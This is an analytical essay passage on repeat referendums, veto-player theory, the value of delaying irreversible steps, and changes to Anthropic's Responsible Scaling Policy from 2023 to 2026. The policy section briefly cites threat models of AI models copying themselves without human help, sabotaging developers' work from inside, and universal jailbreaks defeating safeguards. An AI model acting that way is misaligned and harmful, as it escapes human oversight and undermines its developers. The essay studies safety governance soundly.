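|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Maastricht, June 1992 | 83.1% | 49.3% | 40.5% | 41.7% |
| Denmark, Maastricht, May 1993 | 86.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% | 37.1% |
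| Ireland, Nice, June 2001 | 34.8% | 46.1% | 15.8% | 18.5% |
| Ireland, Nice, October 2002 | 49.5% | 62.9% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Ireland, Lisbon, June 2008 | 53.1% | 46.6% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| Ireland, Lisbon, October 2009 | 59.0% | 67.1% | 39.4% | 19.3% |

Danish voters first rejected the Maastricht Treaty by 46,847 votes, although parliament had backed it by 130 to 25. According to Svensson (1994), in *The Danish Yes to Maastricht and Edinburgh*, seven of the eight parties in parliament then agreed to demand four exemptions, covering the common defence, the single currency, EU citizenship, and the transfer of powers over justice and policing. The other governments largely accepted these at a summit in Edinburgh in December 1992.

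Some of the exemptions changed little, because the treaty already let Denmark stay out of the currency unless a later referendum approved joining, and it imposed no specific duties on defence or policing. But opinion shifted at once, and a poll soon after the summit found 54% intending to vote Yes and 24% No. Svensson calls the campaign "rather short and dull", and the Yes side lost a little ground during it. The totals in Statistics Denmark's *National elections* show that the No side lost about 180,000 votes between the two referendums even though turnout rose, so many people probably switched sides.

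Ireland's first referendum on the Treaty of Nice failed on a turnout of barely a third. The government then obtained an EU declaration on Ireland's military neutrality. It also added a clause to the constitutional amendment that barred the country from joining a common EU defence, as referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Twenty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 2002* records. In the second referendum, the Yes vote doubled to 906,317, while the No vote rose by only about 5,400 from the total recorded in referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Twenty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 2001*.

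The political scientist Richard Sinnott, in *No vote stagnated while Yes side gained hugely*, concludes that the extra turnout went almost entirely to the Yes side. Polls in both campaigns found somewhat over 40% of people inclined to vote Yes and a little over a quarter inclined to vote No. On this account, there was already a majority for the treaty in 2001, but much of it did not vote. Sinnott warns that there must have been some movement in both directions that the totals don't show.

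Before the second Lisbon vote, the Irish government obtained guarantees on taxation, abortion and neutrality, a declaration on workers' rights, and a promise that every member state would keep a seat on the European Commission. In *The Treaty of Lisbon after the Second Irish Referendum*, a House of Commons Library paper, Miller (2009) describes the vote as politically "predicated on concessions". But the financial crisis had also struck between the votes, and unemployment was above 12%. A quarter of those who had voted No in 2008 voted Yes the second time.

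### Concessions, turnout and higher stakes

Atikcan (2015) interviewed 38 Danish and Irish campaigners from both sides for *The puzzle of double referendums in the European Union*, the most detailed account of how the Yes campaigns won. In all three cases, the government first got assurances on the subjects the No campaign had used most effectively, which gave it a reason to ask again. The Yes side then stressed the dangers of a second refusal. Irish campaigners told Atikcan they had learned this from Denmark, and they invited Danish politicians over to discuss it.

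Raising the stakes changes what voters think they are choosing between. In 1992 the Danish No side said that rejecting Maastricht would not affect the country's membership of the European Community. In the second campaign Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who had been foreign minister during the first, argued that another No would mean leaving. In agenda-setting terms, the reversion point (what happens if the proposal fails) had become worse, at least in voters' minds. The threat was debatable, and opponents replied that a second No would instead kill the treaty, because the British government had said it would not put the treaty through the House of Commons if Denmark rejected it again.

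Some voters had reason to think ahead, as the foresighted approver does in the bargaining models. During the first Lisbon campaign, opponents used the slogan "Ireland Can Do Better" and pointed to Nice as evidence that voting No brings a better offer. This argument was harder to make once the better offer had arrived. A spokesman for Libertas, one of the No groups, told Atikcan that the other side "took the negotiating table away".

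The Irish government also controlled some of the conditions of debate. Before the second Nice vote, it stopped the official Referendum Commission from presenting the arguments for and against. Between the Lisbon votes, it closed the National Forum on Europe, which had held public debates around the country. No campaigners lost a platform each time. The Yes side also worked harder. According to Good Authority, a political science site, one side was far better organised in the first Lisbon campaign, but this gap had disappeared by the second.

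Concessions probably mattered most in Denmark, where opinion moved before the campaign began, although fear of exclusion may have contributed. Turnout accounts for nearly all of the change in the Nice totals, but the defence clause may also have helped. Surveys that Atikcan cites found that Yes and No voters differed about half as much in their views on neutrality the second time. For Lisbon, the surveys link Yes votes both to awareness of the guarantees and to the hope that ratification would ease the economic crisis. Because the guarantees and the crisis arrived together, nobody can say how the vote would have gone with only one of them.

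By the time each of the three governments asked again, the offer or the circumstances had changed, so the treaty votes cannot show the effect of repetition alone. They do show that a proposer who can ask again has time to change the offer, who votes, or how risky refusing seems. A company board has roughly the same members at both meetings, so a proposer cannot win there by raising turnout, as the Irish government did with Nice. But the proposer can still make concessions or warn that refusing has become more dangerous, for example because competitors are pulling ahead.

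### Second defeats, and defeats that nobody retried

Norway's voters refused to join the European Community in 1972, with 53.5% against. In 1994 the government asked them about joining the EU, the Community's successor, on newly negotiated terms. Finland and Sweden had voted to join weeks earlier, but 52.2% of Norwegian voters still said No, only 1.3 percentage points fewer than in 1972.

In Quebec's first vote on sovereignty, in 1980, 59.6% voted against giving the provincial government a mandate to negotiate it. In 1995 only 50.6% voted No, a margin of about 54,000 votes. The chance of success had clearly risen, yet the province held no third vote in the next thirty years. After the second defeat, its premier, Lucien Bouchard, said that another referendum would have to wait for "winning conditions". A proposer has reason not to retry if it fears that another loss would damage its cause.

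The Danish No of 1992 delayed the Maastricht treaty by less than a year, but the exemptions Denmark won afterwards lasted for decades, longer than the treaty's opponents had predicted in 1993. When the government asked voters to adopt the euro in 2000, 53% refused. Danes also kept the exemption on justice and policing in a 2015 referendum. They gave up the one on defence only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

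In 2005 voters in France (54.7%) and the Netherlands (61.5%) rejected a proposed constitution for the EU, and neither government asked them again. Atikcan points out that only small member states have held second votes on EU treaties, because a large country's refusal can stop a treaty, while a small country that refuses mostly isolates itself. The Netherlands is not large, but it voted three days after France's rejection had put the constitution in doubt. European leaders then moved much of the constitution's content into the Lisbon Treaty, which the French and Dutch parliaments ratified without returning to voters.

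### Selection in repeated votes

Governments can choose which defeats to retry, and they tend to choose the ones they expect to reverse. Suppose that half of the governments that lose a referendum would have an 80% chance of winning a second vote, and the other half a 10% chance. If governments can see from polls which group they are in, and only the stronger half ask again, second votes will succeed 80% of the time, compared with 45% if every government asked again.

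Denmark's government called its second vote with a 30-point lead in the polls. The three treaty defeats were also narrow, with the No side never above 54%. The three wins could also be chance, since if each second vote had an even chance of succeeding, all three would succeed one time in eight.

School budget votes in New York show how large this bias can be, but also that it does not explain everything. In 2011 voters defeated 45 budgets, and 22 of those districts adopted a contingency budget without a second vote. The other 23 tried again and 14 won, which is 61% of the second votes but only 31% of all the defeated budgets. Between 2012 and 2019, by contrast, 118 of the 120 districts that lost tried again, and 102 won. Because almost every district retried, selection can hardly explain that 86% success rate.

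Waiting for favourable conditions is consistent with the repetition argument, so a proposer's successes are still real when it chose the moment to try. But they are a poor guide to how often a less patient proposer would win. The 80% in the example above is the chance of winning at moments the government picked, so applying it to each of ten attempts at arbitrary times would greatly exaggerate the danger to a rule.

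### Whether it is fair to ask again

Svensson defends the Danish votes as democratic, using the political theorist Robert Dahl's standard that a government should keep responding to its citizens' preferences. The No vote in 1992 forced the government to seek different terms, and the voters then judged those terms. They were free to refuse again, as the Norwegians did. Turnout also rose in all three repeat votes on treaties. This matters most for Nice, because fewer than one in five eligible voters had blocked that treaty in 2001. Some legal systems restrict repeat votes, but Ireland's Supreme Court found the second Lisbon referendum compatible with the constitution.

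This defence depends on the offer having changed. Nikolaj Petersen, a Danish political scientist whom Svensson quotes, thought it would be "democratically suspect" to hold a second vote on the same treaty with only a new declaration attached. Danish opponents said this was what happened. After the second Lisbon vote, Sinn Féin president Gerry Adams similarly complained that the political establishment had ignored the voters' first decision, according to the EU agency Eurofound.

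Even when a second vote offers better terms, a government that asks again after a narrow No but not after a narrow Yes gives its own side more chances to win. French voters approved the Maastricht Treaty in September 1992 with 51%, about as thin a majority as the Danish one against it that June, and their government did not ask them to vote again.

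## Veto players and the difficulty of restoring a loosened rule

After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, their government was able to ask them again within a year. Their approval in 1993 was much harder to undo because, short of leaving the Union, Denmark could change the treaty only with the consent of every other member state. The repetition argument likewise assumes that a decision to loosen a rule is harder to reverse than a refusal to loosen it. Political scientists have a good account of when decisions are hard to reverse. It implies that tightening a rule is hard to reverse for the same reason as loosening one, and that neither is hard to reverse where a single body decides.

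### Rules that nobody can move

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The term comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who wanted a single way to compare very different systems of government. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) distinguished institutional veto players, such as the American president and the two chambers of Congress, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government.

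A change can pass only if every veto player likes the result at least as much as the status quo. Suppose one veto player's ideal point is 20 and another's is 40 on the laxity scale, where higher numbers mean laxer rules. The table shows what each would accept from different starting points.

| Status quo | Player at 20 accepts | Player at 40 accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 70 | 10 to 30 |
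| 20 | only 20 | 20 to 60 | only 20 |
| 30 | 10 to 30 | 30 to 50 | only 30 |
| 40 | 0 to 40 | only 40 | only 40 |
| 50 | 0 to 50 | 30 to 50 | 30 to 50 |

If the rule starts at 10, the players who prefer 20 and 40 both want it looser. The player at 40 will propose 30, the laxest rule the other accepts. The player at 20 would then like to tighten the rule to 20, but the player at 40 blocks any tightening. Any rule between 20 and 40 is stuck, because moving it either way takes it further from what one of the players wants.

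The last row of the table shows the reverse of the first. If the rule starts at 50, both players agree to tighten it, perhaps as far as 30, and the player at 20 then blocks any return to 50. A veto protects whatever rule is in force, strict or lax. Tsebelis makes the same point about policy in general in *Veto Players* (2002), and he declines to call stability good or bad because that depends on whether one likes the status quo.

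Change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises, as their views diverge, and as each becomes more united internally. Tsebelis found that parliamentary democracies with one or a few veto players passed significant laws on working time and conditions more often than those with many. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the European Union as another example. Until 1987 the Council of Ministers, where member governments vote on laws, usually acted only by unanimity, so every government was a veto player. After a new treaty introduced qualified majority voting, the EU passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years.

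Adding a veto player does not always make a rule harder to change. In the example, a third player at 30 would make no difference, because it would accept any change that the players at 20 and 40 both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed. A third player at 60 would widen the stuck range to 20–60, which would protect lax rules from tightening but give a strict rule no extra protection. Adding an approver would make a strict safety rule harder to loosen only if that approver were stricter than the player at 20.

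Tsebelis's theory also excludes side deals, because they would make almost any outcome acceptable. For example, the player at 40 might agree to restore a stricter rule in return for a favour on taxes or defence. The theory therefore probably overstates how hard it is to change a rule where politicians trade votes across issues.

### Gridlock in Congress

A legislature that nominally decides by majority can have hidden veto players. In the US Senate, opponents can block most bills by prolonging debate, and ending such a filibuster takes 60 of 100 votes. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *Pivotal Politics*, the political scientist Krehbiel argues that the decisive legislator is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority.

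Suppose the ideal points of the 100 senators run evenly from 1 to 100 on the laxity scale. Changing a rule takes 60 votes, so loosening it requires the agreement of the senator at 41, and tightening it requires the agreement of the senator at 60. Any rule between 41 and 60 is stuck, even though most senators would like to change nearly all of them. If a strict president vetoes any loosening, supporters need 67 votes, including that of the senator at 34, so the stuck range grows to 34 to 60.

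Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, concludes that supermajority procedures predictably produce gridlock, even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. This implies that a federal law weakening AI rules would be hard to repeal, but also hard to pass. It could pass only if existing policy were well outside the range where these procedures block change, or if there were a large change in who holds the decisive seats.

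In lecture slides on the theory for *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik (2020) notes that moderate rules are hard to move, while extreme ones can move far. The slides also list what the model omits, including parties, interest groups and any second dimension of policy. Tests of the model against congressional voting and lawmaking have had mixed results, so its precise boundaries for which rules are stuck are better used as an illustration than as a forecast.

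### When a change of mind is temporary

When a veto player briefly changes its mind, the rule can stay changed long afterward. In the earlier example, the players' ideal points are 20 and 40, and the rule now starts at 20. A scare about foreign competition raises the strict player's ideal point to 35 for a year. During that year it will accept anything up to 50, so the other player proposes its own ideal of 40, and the rule moves there. When the scare is over, the strict player wants the old rule back, but the other player vetoes the change.

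Temporary arrangements can last for decades. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) gives the example of the Barnett formula, which British governments use to adjust public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The formula began as a stopgap in 1978 and was still in use almost forty years later.

An accident could have the opposite effect to the scare. If the rule is at 40 and a disaster lowers the lax player's ideal point to 25 for a year, the strict player can propose 20 and the lax player will accept. When the lax player later wants 40 again, the strict player will block it. Loosening and tightening the rule each require one player's ideal point to shift by at least 10 points. The strict player agrees to go from 20 to 40 only if its ideal point rises to at least 30, and the lax player agrees to go from 40 to 20 only if its ideal point falls to 30 or lower.

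Veto players make both loosening and restoration less likely (a and b in the two-way model), which delays change without favouring laxity. A ratchet appears only if strict players give in more often, or concede more, than lax ones do. This may happen in AI, where commercial pressure is constant and disasters large enough to frighten a company or a legislature are rare. But the ratchet then comes from the pressure as well as the veto, and a run of serious accidents would make it tighten rules instead.

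The same pressure does not loosen the rule further each time it returns. If the scare had raised the strict player's ideal from 20 to only 25, the rule would have moved to 30. A second scare would loosen the rule further only if it pushed the strict player's ideal beyond 30.

### Players who expect to be blocked

The strict player in these examples is short-sighted. A player that looks ahead and expects the other to block any return to the stricter rule has a reason to refuse even a loosening that it currently wants. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models this problem with two players who repeatedly choose between two policies. Both must agree to a change, and their preferences shift over time. The paper gives the example of a recession in which everyone favours more public spending. Fiscal conservatives may still vote against it because they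 fear that liberals will veto cuts when the economy recovers.

A strict player can sensibly refuse to loosen a rule, even for a short-term gain, if restoring it requires another player's consent. Suppose the strict player would gain 3 this year from a looser rule but lose 1 in every later year that the rule stays loose. If the other player agrees to restore the rule at the end of each later year with probability 0.1, the rule will stay loose for another ten years on average. The expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain of 3, so the strict player refuses. A decider who needed nobody's consent would loosen the rule, gain the 3 and tighten it again.

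The caution also reinforces itself. When each player guards the status quo it prefers, disagreements become more common, so the rule in force lasts longer and players have even more reason to guard it. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that negotiations can stop completely, even between players with almost identical preferences, if both are patient enough. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), their later paper on lawmaking, finds that the effect grows with the degree of consensus required, the volatility of the environment and the polarisation that players expect.

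Far-sighted veto players therefore protect a rule against temporary pressure better than the simple theory suggests. But they also refuse corrections that everyone thinks are right at the time, including fixes to a badly designed safety rule. Dziuda and Loeper recommend provisions that end a policy on a set date, so that restoring the old rule doesn't require a second agreement.

Dziuda and Loeper show that requiring more votes to loosen a rule than to tighten it, an obvious remedy for a ratchet, can leave the strict rule in force less often. A player who prefers the lax rule will see that any tightening would be very hard to reverse, and will resist tightenings that it might otherwise have accepted. This resistance can outweigh the intended effect of the higher threshold for loosening. It doesn't always do so, but the possibility means that nobody can predict the effect of a lopsided voting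 rule from the vote thresholds alone.

Buisseret and Bernhardt study a proposer who does not know who will hold the power to propose and to veto next year. Their basic model has a far-sighted proposer and a short-sighted veto player. Suppose the rule is at 10 on the laxity scale and this year's approver has an ideal point of 30. A proposer who wants laxity could then get 50 at once, but its best proposal depends on who will propose and veto next year.

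If next year's approver is likely to be much stricter, the proposer should take 50 now, because the two sides will then be deadlocked and the rule will stay at 50. If the next approver is likely to have an ideal point of 45, the proposer should consider waiting. An approver at 45 would accept a change from 10 to 80, but would accept nothing laxer than 50 if the rule were already there. Someone who wants strict rules might also control next year's proposals and face an approver at 20. That approver would accept a change from 50 to 0, the strictest possible rule, but would not tighten a rule already at 10. Loosening the rule to 50 could therefore lead to a stricter rule than the original.

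Defenders can use the same logic by conceding something early. If they move the rule from 10 to 30 this year, an approver at 45 will accept at most 60 next year instead of 80. Buisseret and Bernhardt read Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867 this way. A Conservative government gave many working-class men the vote, which by one historian's account postponed further reform for nearly twenty years. A modest loosening of a safety rule may likewise protect it from a larger one later, so it is risky to count every loosening as a defeat.

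### When one body decides

Most of these difficulties disappear if a single person or body can change the rule alone. That decision-maker has one ideal point, so there is no range in which the rule is stuck. If the ideal moves from 20 to 40, the rule follows, and if the ideal moves back, the rule does too, so restoring the rule is as easy as loosening it.

A board of directors that decides by simple majority acts much like a single decision-maker. As Dziuda and Loeper explain, only one voter is pivotal under majority rule, and that voter can get the status quo changed whenever it wishes, so it can vote for what it wants at the time without needing to guard a favourable status quo. This does not hold if each director has a veto, or if managers control which proposals reach the board and never propose a tightening.

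If a company's board alone can amend its safety framework, a clause that stays loose for years is weak evidence of a ratchet. The directors may still prefer it loose. Or competitors or investors may have made the strict version too expensive, in which case the board would restore it once the pressure ended. Neither explanation requires the third premise of the repetition argument. Tsebelis stresses that systems with few veto players may or may not have unstable policies, since a single decider whose views don't change has no reason to change the rule.

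A third possibility is that a loosened rule stays loose because people stop paying attention to it, which can resemble a ratchet. A state electorate voting by majority acts as a single decision-maker, yet the results of close American state referendums tend to last. After a hundred years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that people lost interest after the vote. Restoring a framework similarly requires someone to notice the old clause, remember why it mattered and put it on an agenda, which is much easier to arrange than an opponent's consent.

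### How a veto player can gain by degrees

A veto can do more than preserve the status quo. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models a three-member committee that repeatedly divides a fixed sum. In each period, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. The proposal passes if the member with the veto and at least one other member vote for it. Otherwise, the previous division applies again.

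Suppose the veto player has 40 units out of 100, a second member has 60 and a third has none. When the veto player's turn to propose comes, it can take everything from the second member and buy the third member's vote. The third member has nothing to lose in the current period, but it won't accept just anything. The more the veto player holds, the less the third member can win when its own turn to propose comes. In the equilibrium that Nunnari derives, the third member's price is

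δ / (3 − 2δ) × the richer member's share

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that members give to the next period relative to the current one. If δ is 0.75, the price is half of 60. The third member gets 30, the veto player gets 70 and the second member gets nothing. On its next turn the veto player buys the second member's vote for 15 and keeps 85, and on the turn after that it keeps 92.5. When another member proposes, the veto player refuses to give up what it already has, so its share never falls.

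Patience slows this process but doesn't stop it. If δ is 0.5, the veto player must offer an amount equal to a quarter of the richer member's share to win a vote, and its own share rises from 40 to 85 on its first turn. If members care only about the present, it can take everything within two turns. A patient veto player will sometimes accept a smaller share for now if the change leaves one of the others with nothing, because it can later win that member's vote with a small offer and may then gain more than it gave up.

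In the model, the veto player's gains depend on each agreement remaining in force until another replaces it. The veto player must also be able to divide the other two players, since it needs only one of their votes, and it must have some chance to propose. Otherwise, if it can never propose, it keeps its original share forever in Nunnari's main equilibrium. Tsebelis traces the idea that a veto alone is weak back to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the common people "had only the right of protesting by their veto" while their opponents held executive power.

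Patience (δ) also affects which divisions can last. When the three members are equally likely to propose and δ is below 0.6, the only division that can last forever gives everything to the veto player. When δ is above about 0.68, the model also has equilibria in which all three keep something permanently. Nunnari excludes these by requiring that small changes in the starting division have small effects and that members choose consistently. Both requirements are standard in this kind of theory, but real negotiators need not satisfy them. Diermeier and Fong's result, in which members protect one another from a permanent proposer, also depends on which equilibrium is selected. Nunnari shows that equilibria without such protection exist even when the parties divide indivisible units, as they do in Diermeier and Fong's model.

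Nunnari tested the model on 96 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, who divided 60 units, worth two dollars, in each round. A die roll decided whether the game continued, and the chance that it did was three-quarters in the patient groups and one-half in the impatient ones. The veto player's average share rose over the rounds, and faster in the impatient groups. Once a veto player held at least two-thirds of the money, it still held at least two-thirds after the next round about 97% of the time.

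Under the model, any division that gives all three members a substantial share should collapse immediately. Among the students, however, divisions that gave everyone at least a quarter survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in the patient groups and 55% of the time in the impatient groups. A fairly equal settlement was therefore harder to break than the theory implies, though it did not last indefinitely. Legislators may also behave differently from students playing for two dollars.

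Applied to AI rules, the model is about bargaining over a package whose parts matter to different people. For example, a governor who can propose amendments may dislike an AI law that one group of legislators values for its whistleblower protections and another for its safety audits. The governor might win over the first group by keeping the protections while removing the audits, then next year offer the second group something small in return for help removing the protections. If the rule could move only along a single scale of laxity, the players at 20 and 40 would have nothing to exchange, so the rule would stop as soon as it lay between them. The gains also go to whoever holds the veto. A governor who wanted strict rules could add to them in the same gradual way.

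### Restoring a rule without restoring what it protected

Some effects of a rule's absence remain even after the rule is fully restored. Reinstating a ban on publishing model weights affects only later models, and no restored rule can undo an injury or cover the months when it did not apply. Other lapses are easier to repair. A developer that skipped a safety test can usually run it later on the same model, and one that stopped publishing risk reports can start again, although it will have made any decisions in the meantime without that information.

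The two kinds of irreversibility are independent. A chief executive with sole control over a framework can quickly restore a clause even after its absence has done permanent harm. If Congress repeals a reporting duty, reviving it may be politically impossible, even though the missing reports caused no permanent harm. The third premise can therefore hold for a rule controlled by a single decision-maker, but only if the rule governs something irreversible.

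A rule can also be harder to restore when actions taken in its absence can't be undone. A ban on releasing certain weights is less useful once comparable weights are public, so its supporters have less reason to fight for it. Visible harm may have the opposite effect by persuading a lax veto player to accept a stricter rule than before, as in the accident example.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a general argument for caution about irreversible steps. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when its future value is uncertain. Waiting preserves the chance to decide with better information. The value of that chance, called quasi-option value, can justify waiting even when developing now would be worthwhile on average.

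Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. With probability 0.7 publication would do good worth 100, and with probability 0.3 it would do harm worth 200. Publishing now has an expected value of

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

which is better than never publishing. Now suppose that the developer can wait a year, that the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 80, and that by then research will have shown whether publication is safe. The developer will publish only if it is, so waiting is worth

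0.7 × 80 = 56

The entire value of 56 comes from the chance to learn before deciding. Without the new information, publishing a year later would have an expected value of −4, so the developer would do better not to publish at all, which is worth 0.

This result depends on publication being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw the weights after a year, with only a tenth of the harm done, publishing now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, and it would be better to go ahead. This is one reason to treat access through a company's own servers, which the company can cut off, more leniently than publication of the weights.

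The argument also requires the information to arrive during the wait. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of developing land whether or not anyone developed it. If an AI developer can discover a model's dangers only by releasing it, the developer learns nothing about them from a year's delay, and the reason for waiting disappears. AI probably lies between these two cases, because researchers can test for many dangers before release, but some uses and failures become apparent only when many people have access. Limited, reversible access lets a developer learn from use without committing itself.

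The costs of delay can be irreversible too. The OECD notes in its account of quasi-option value that the costs of a policy may be as permanent as the damage it prevents. Its example is investment in equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. With AI, the clearest case would be people who died of a disease that a delayed model could have helped to treat, since relaxing the rule later would not help them. In the numerical example, waiting remains better unless the year's delay destroys more than about 86% of the benefit. But if the chance of harm were 2% instead of 30%, publishing now would be worth 94 and waiting about 78.

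Veto players create a further problem for a strict rule that its supporters defend as a way of buying time. The calculation assumes that the developer can publish once the research shows that publishing is safe. If changing the rule requires several parties' consent, one of them may refuse even then, and a pause meant to last a year could last much longer. If the chance of obtaining consent after good news is only one-half, and refusal is permanent, the value of waiting falls from 56 to 28. If the chance is below about 18%, publishing at the start would have been better.

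## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

When a company's board can amend its safety framework alone, restoring a strict rule should be about as easy as loosening it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest record for checking this. Since September 2023 it has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, and has both loosened and tightened it. The largest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to stop if it could not make a model safe, regardless of what its competitors did. No later version has restored that promise. The repetition argument also predicts that the board would have refused to drop the promise before it finally agreed, but nothing on the public record suggests that it had.

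### Who can change the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of Anthropic's directors. The board must consult the trust but need not follow its advice.

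Nobody outside the company can block an amendment. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log what changed, but not to give advance notice or a chance to comment. The trust can veto some other decisions, including the choice of outside reviewers, but the board could also amend the clauses that grant those vetoes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

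The chief executive and the officer set the agenda, since they decide which changes the board votes on. Read literally, the procedure would prevent directors from proposing to reverse a loosening they regretted. This probably matters little in practice, because a board can tell its chief executive which changes it wants proposed.

Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so amending the RSP may not trigger California's requirement to publish and justify material changes.

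### From version 1.0 to version 2.1

In the first version, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with basic training make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

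Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but under the new one it would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another's outputs. It made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development, and by starting to seek outside experts' views on its assessments.

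Another change let Anthropic choose its own tests instead of running tests fixed in advance, but required it to use them to argue that a model was safely below each threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This requirement became much harder to meet once models could pass most of the easy tests.

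On its page of policy updates, Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0 in a few ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company said the short interval between tests had pushed staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. This is a reasonable argument for a longer interval, but a three-day delay is weak evidence for doubling it. If a company relaxes rules it has failed to meet, its compliance record is little evidence of how strict those rules are.

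In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. And it replaced its promise to define each level's tests in advance with a general commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy's changelog records that the promise was dropped, but the shorter notice on the updates page includes only the new commitment.

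### The insider exclusion of May 2025

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop attackers without a state's resources from stealing a model's weights. Until version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the only insiders explicitly outside its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as skilled employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

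Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, publicly objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. He pointed out that the exclusion covered any employee with access to systems that process model weights, and that outsiders did not know how many employees that was. In his view, safety policies are not supposed to work this way. A threshold does little to restrain a company that weakens the requirement when it reaches the threshold.

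Anthropic called the revision minor and explained why in the changelog. It argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It said few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the overall risk. For models that automate research, it saw the main danger as the models themselves sabotaging the company's work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal them.

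The argument about jailbreaks is the weakest of these. A company can patch a jailbreak or cut off a user, but it cannot recover stolen weights, and one thief can pass them to any number of people. Guarding against theft can therefore be worthwhile even if theft is much rarer than jailbreaking. The claim about the small number of capable employees may well be right, but it depends on the figure that Greenblatt said outsiders lacked.

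Anthropic could leave insiders out of the standard and still protect the weights from them. In October 2024 it had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included an insider threat programme and a requirement for more than one person to authorise access to weights. Nobody outside the company knows whether its security would have met the older standard. If it would have, the change was unnecessary for the release. If not, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use interim measures when it could not put the full safeguards in place immediately, so it could have announced that it was using them and left the standard unchanged.

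Anthropic partly restored protection against insiders in 2026, though not as a firm commitment. It now recommends that developers whose models automate research should show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. It also set a goal of keeping central records of its AI development and searching them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

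### How version 3.0 replaced the pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

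The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model be able to argue strongly that even a state-backed team could not steal it. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports. A company could do all of this and still have a model that a state-backed team could steal.

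Anthropic kept a duty to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate or dramatically accelerate research.

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
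- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing safety case, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A more likely situation falls in between, where several companies have highly capable models and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. This follows from its reasoning that stopping alone would achieve little, but it means one such competitor can release Anthropic from the obligation. A third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety improvement if doing so would cost it no more than it cost the competitor, but doesn't necessarily require a delay.

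The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it grades its own progress. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The roadmap goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Greenblatt had complained about a similar kind of weakening in the insider exclusion.

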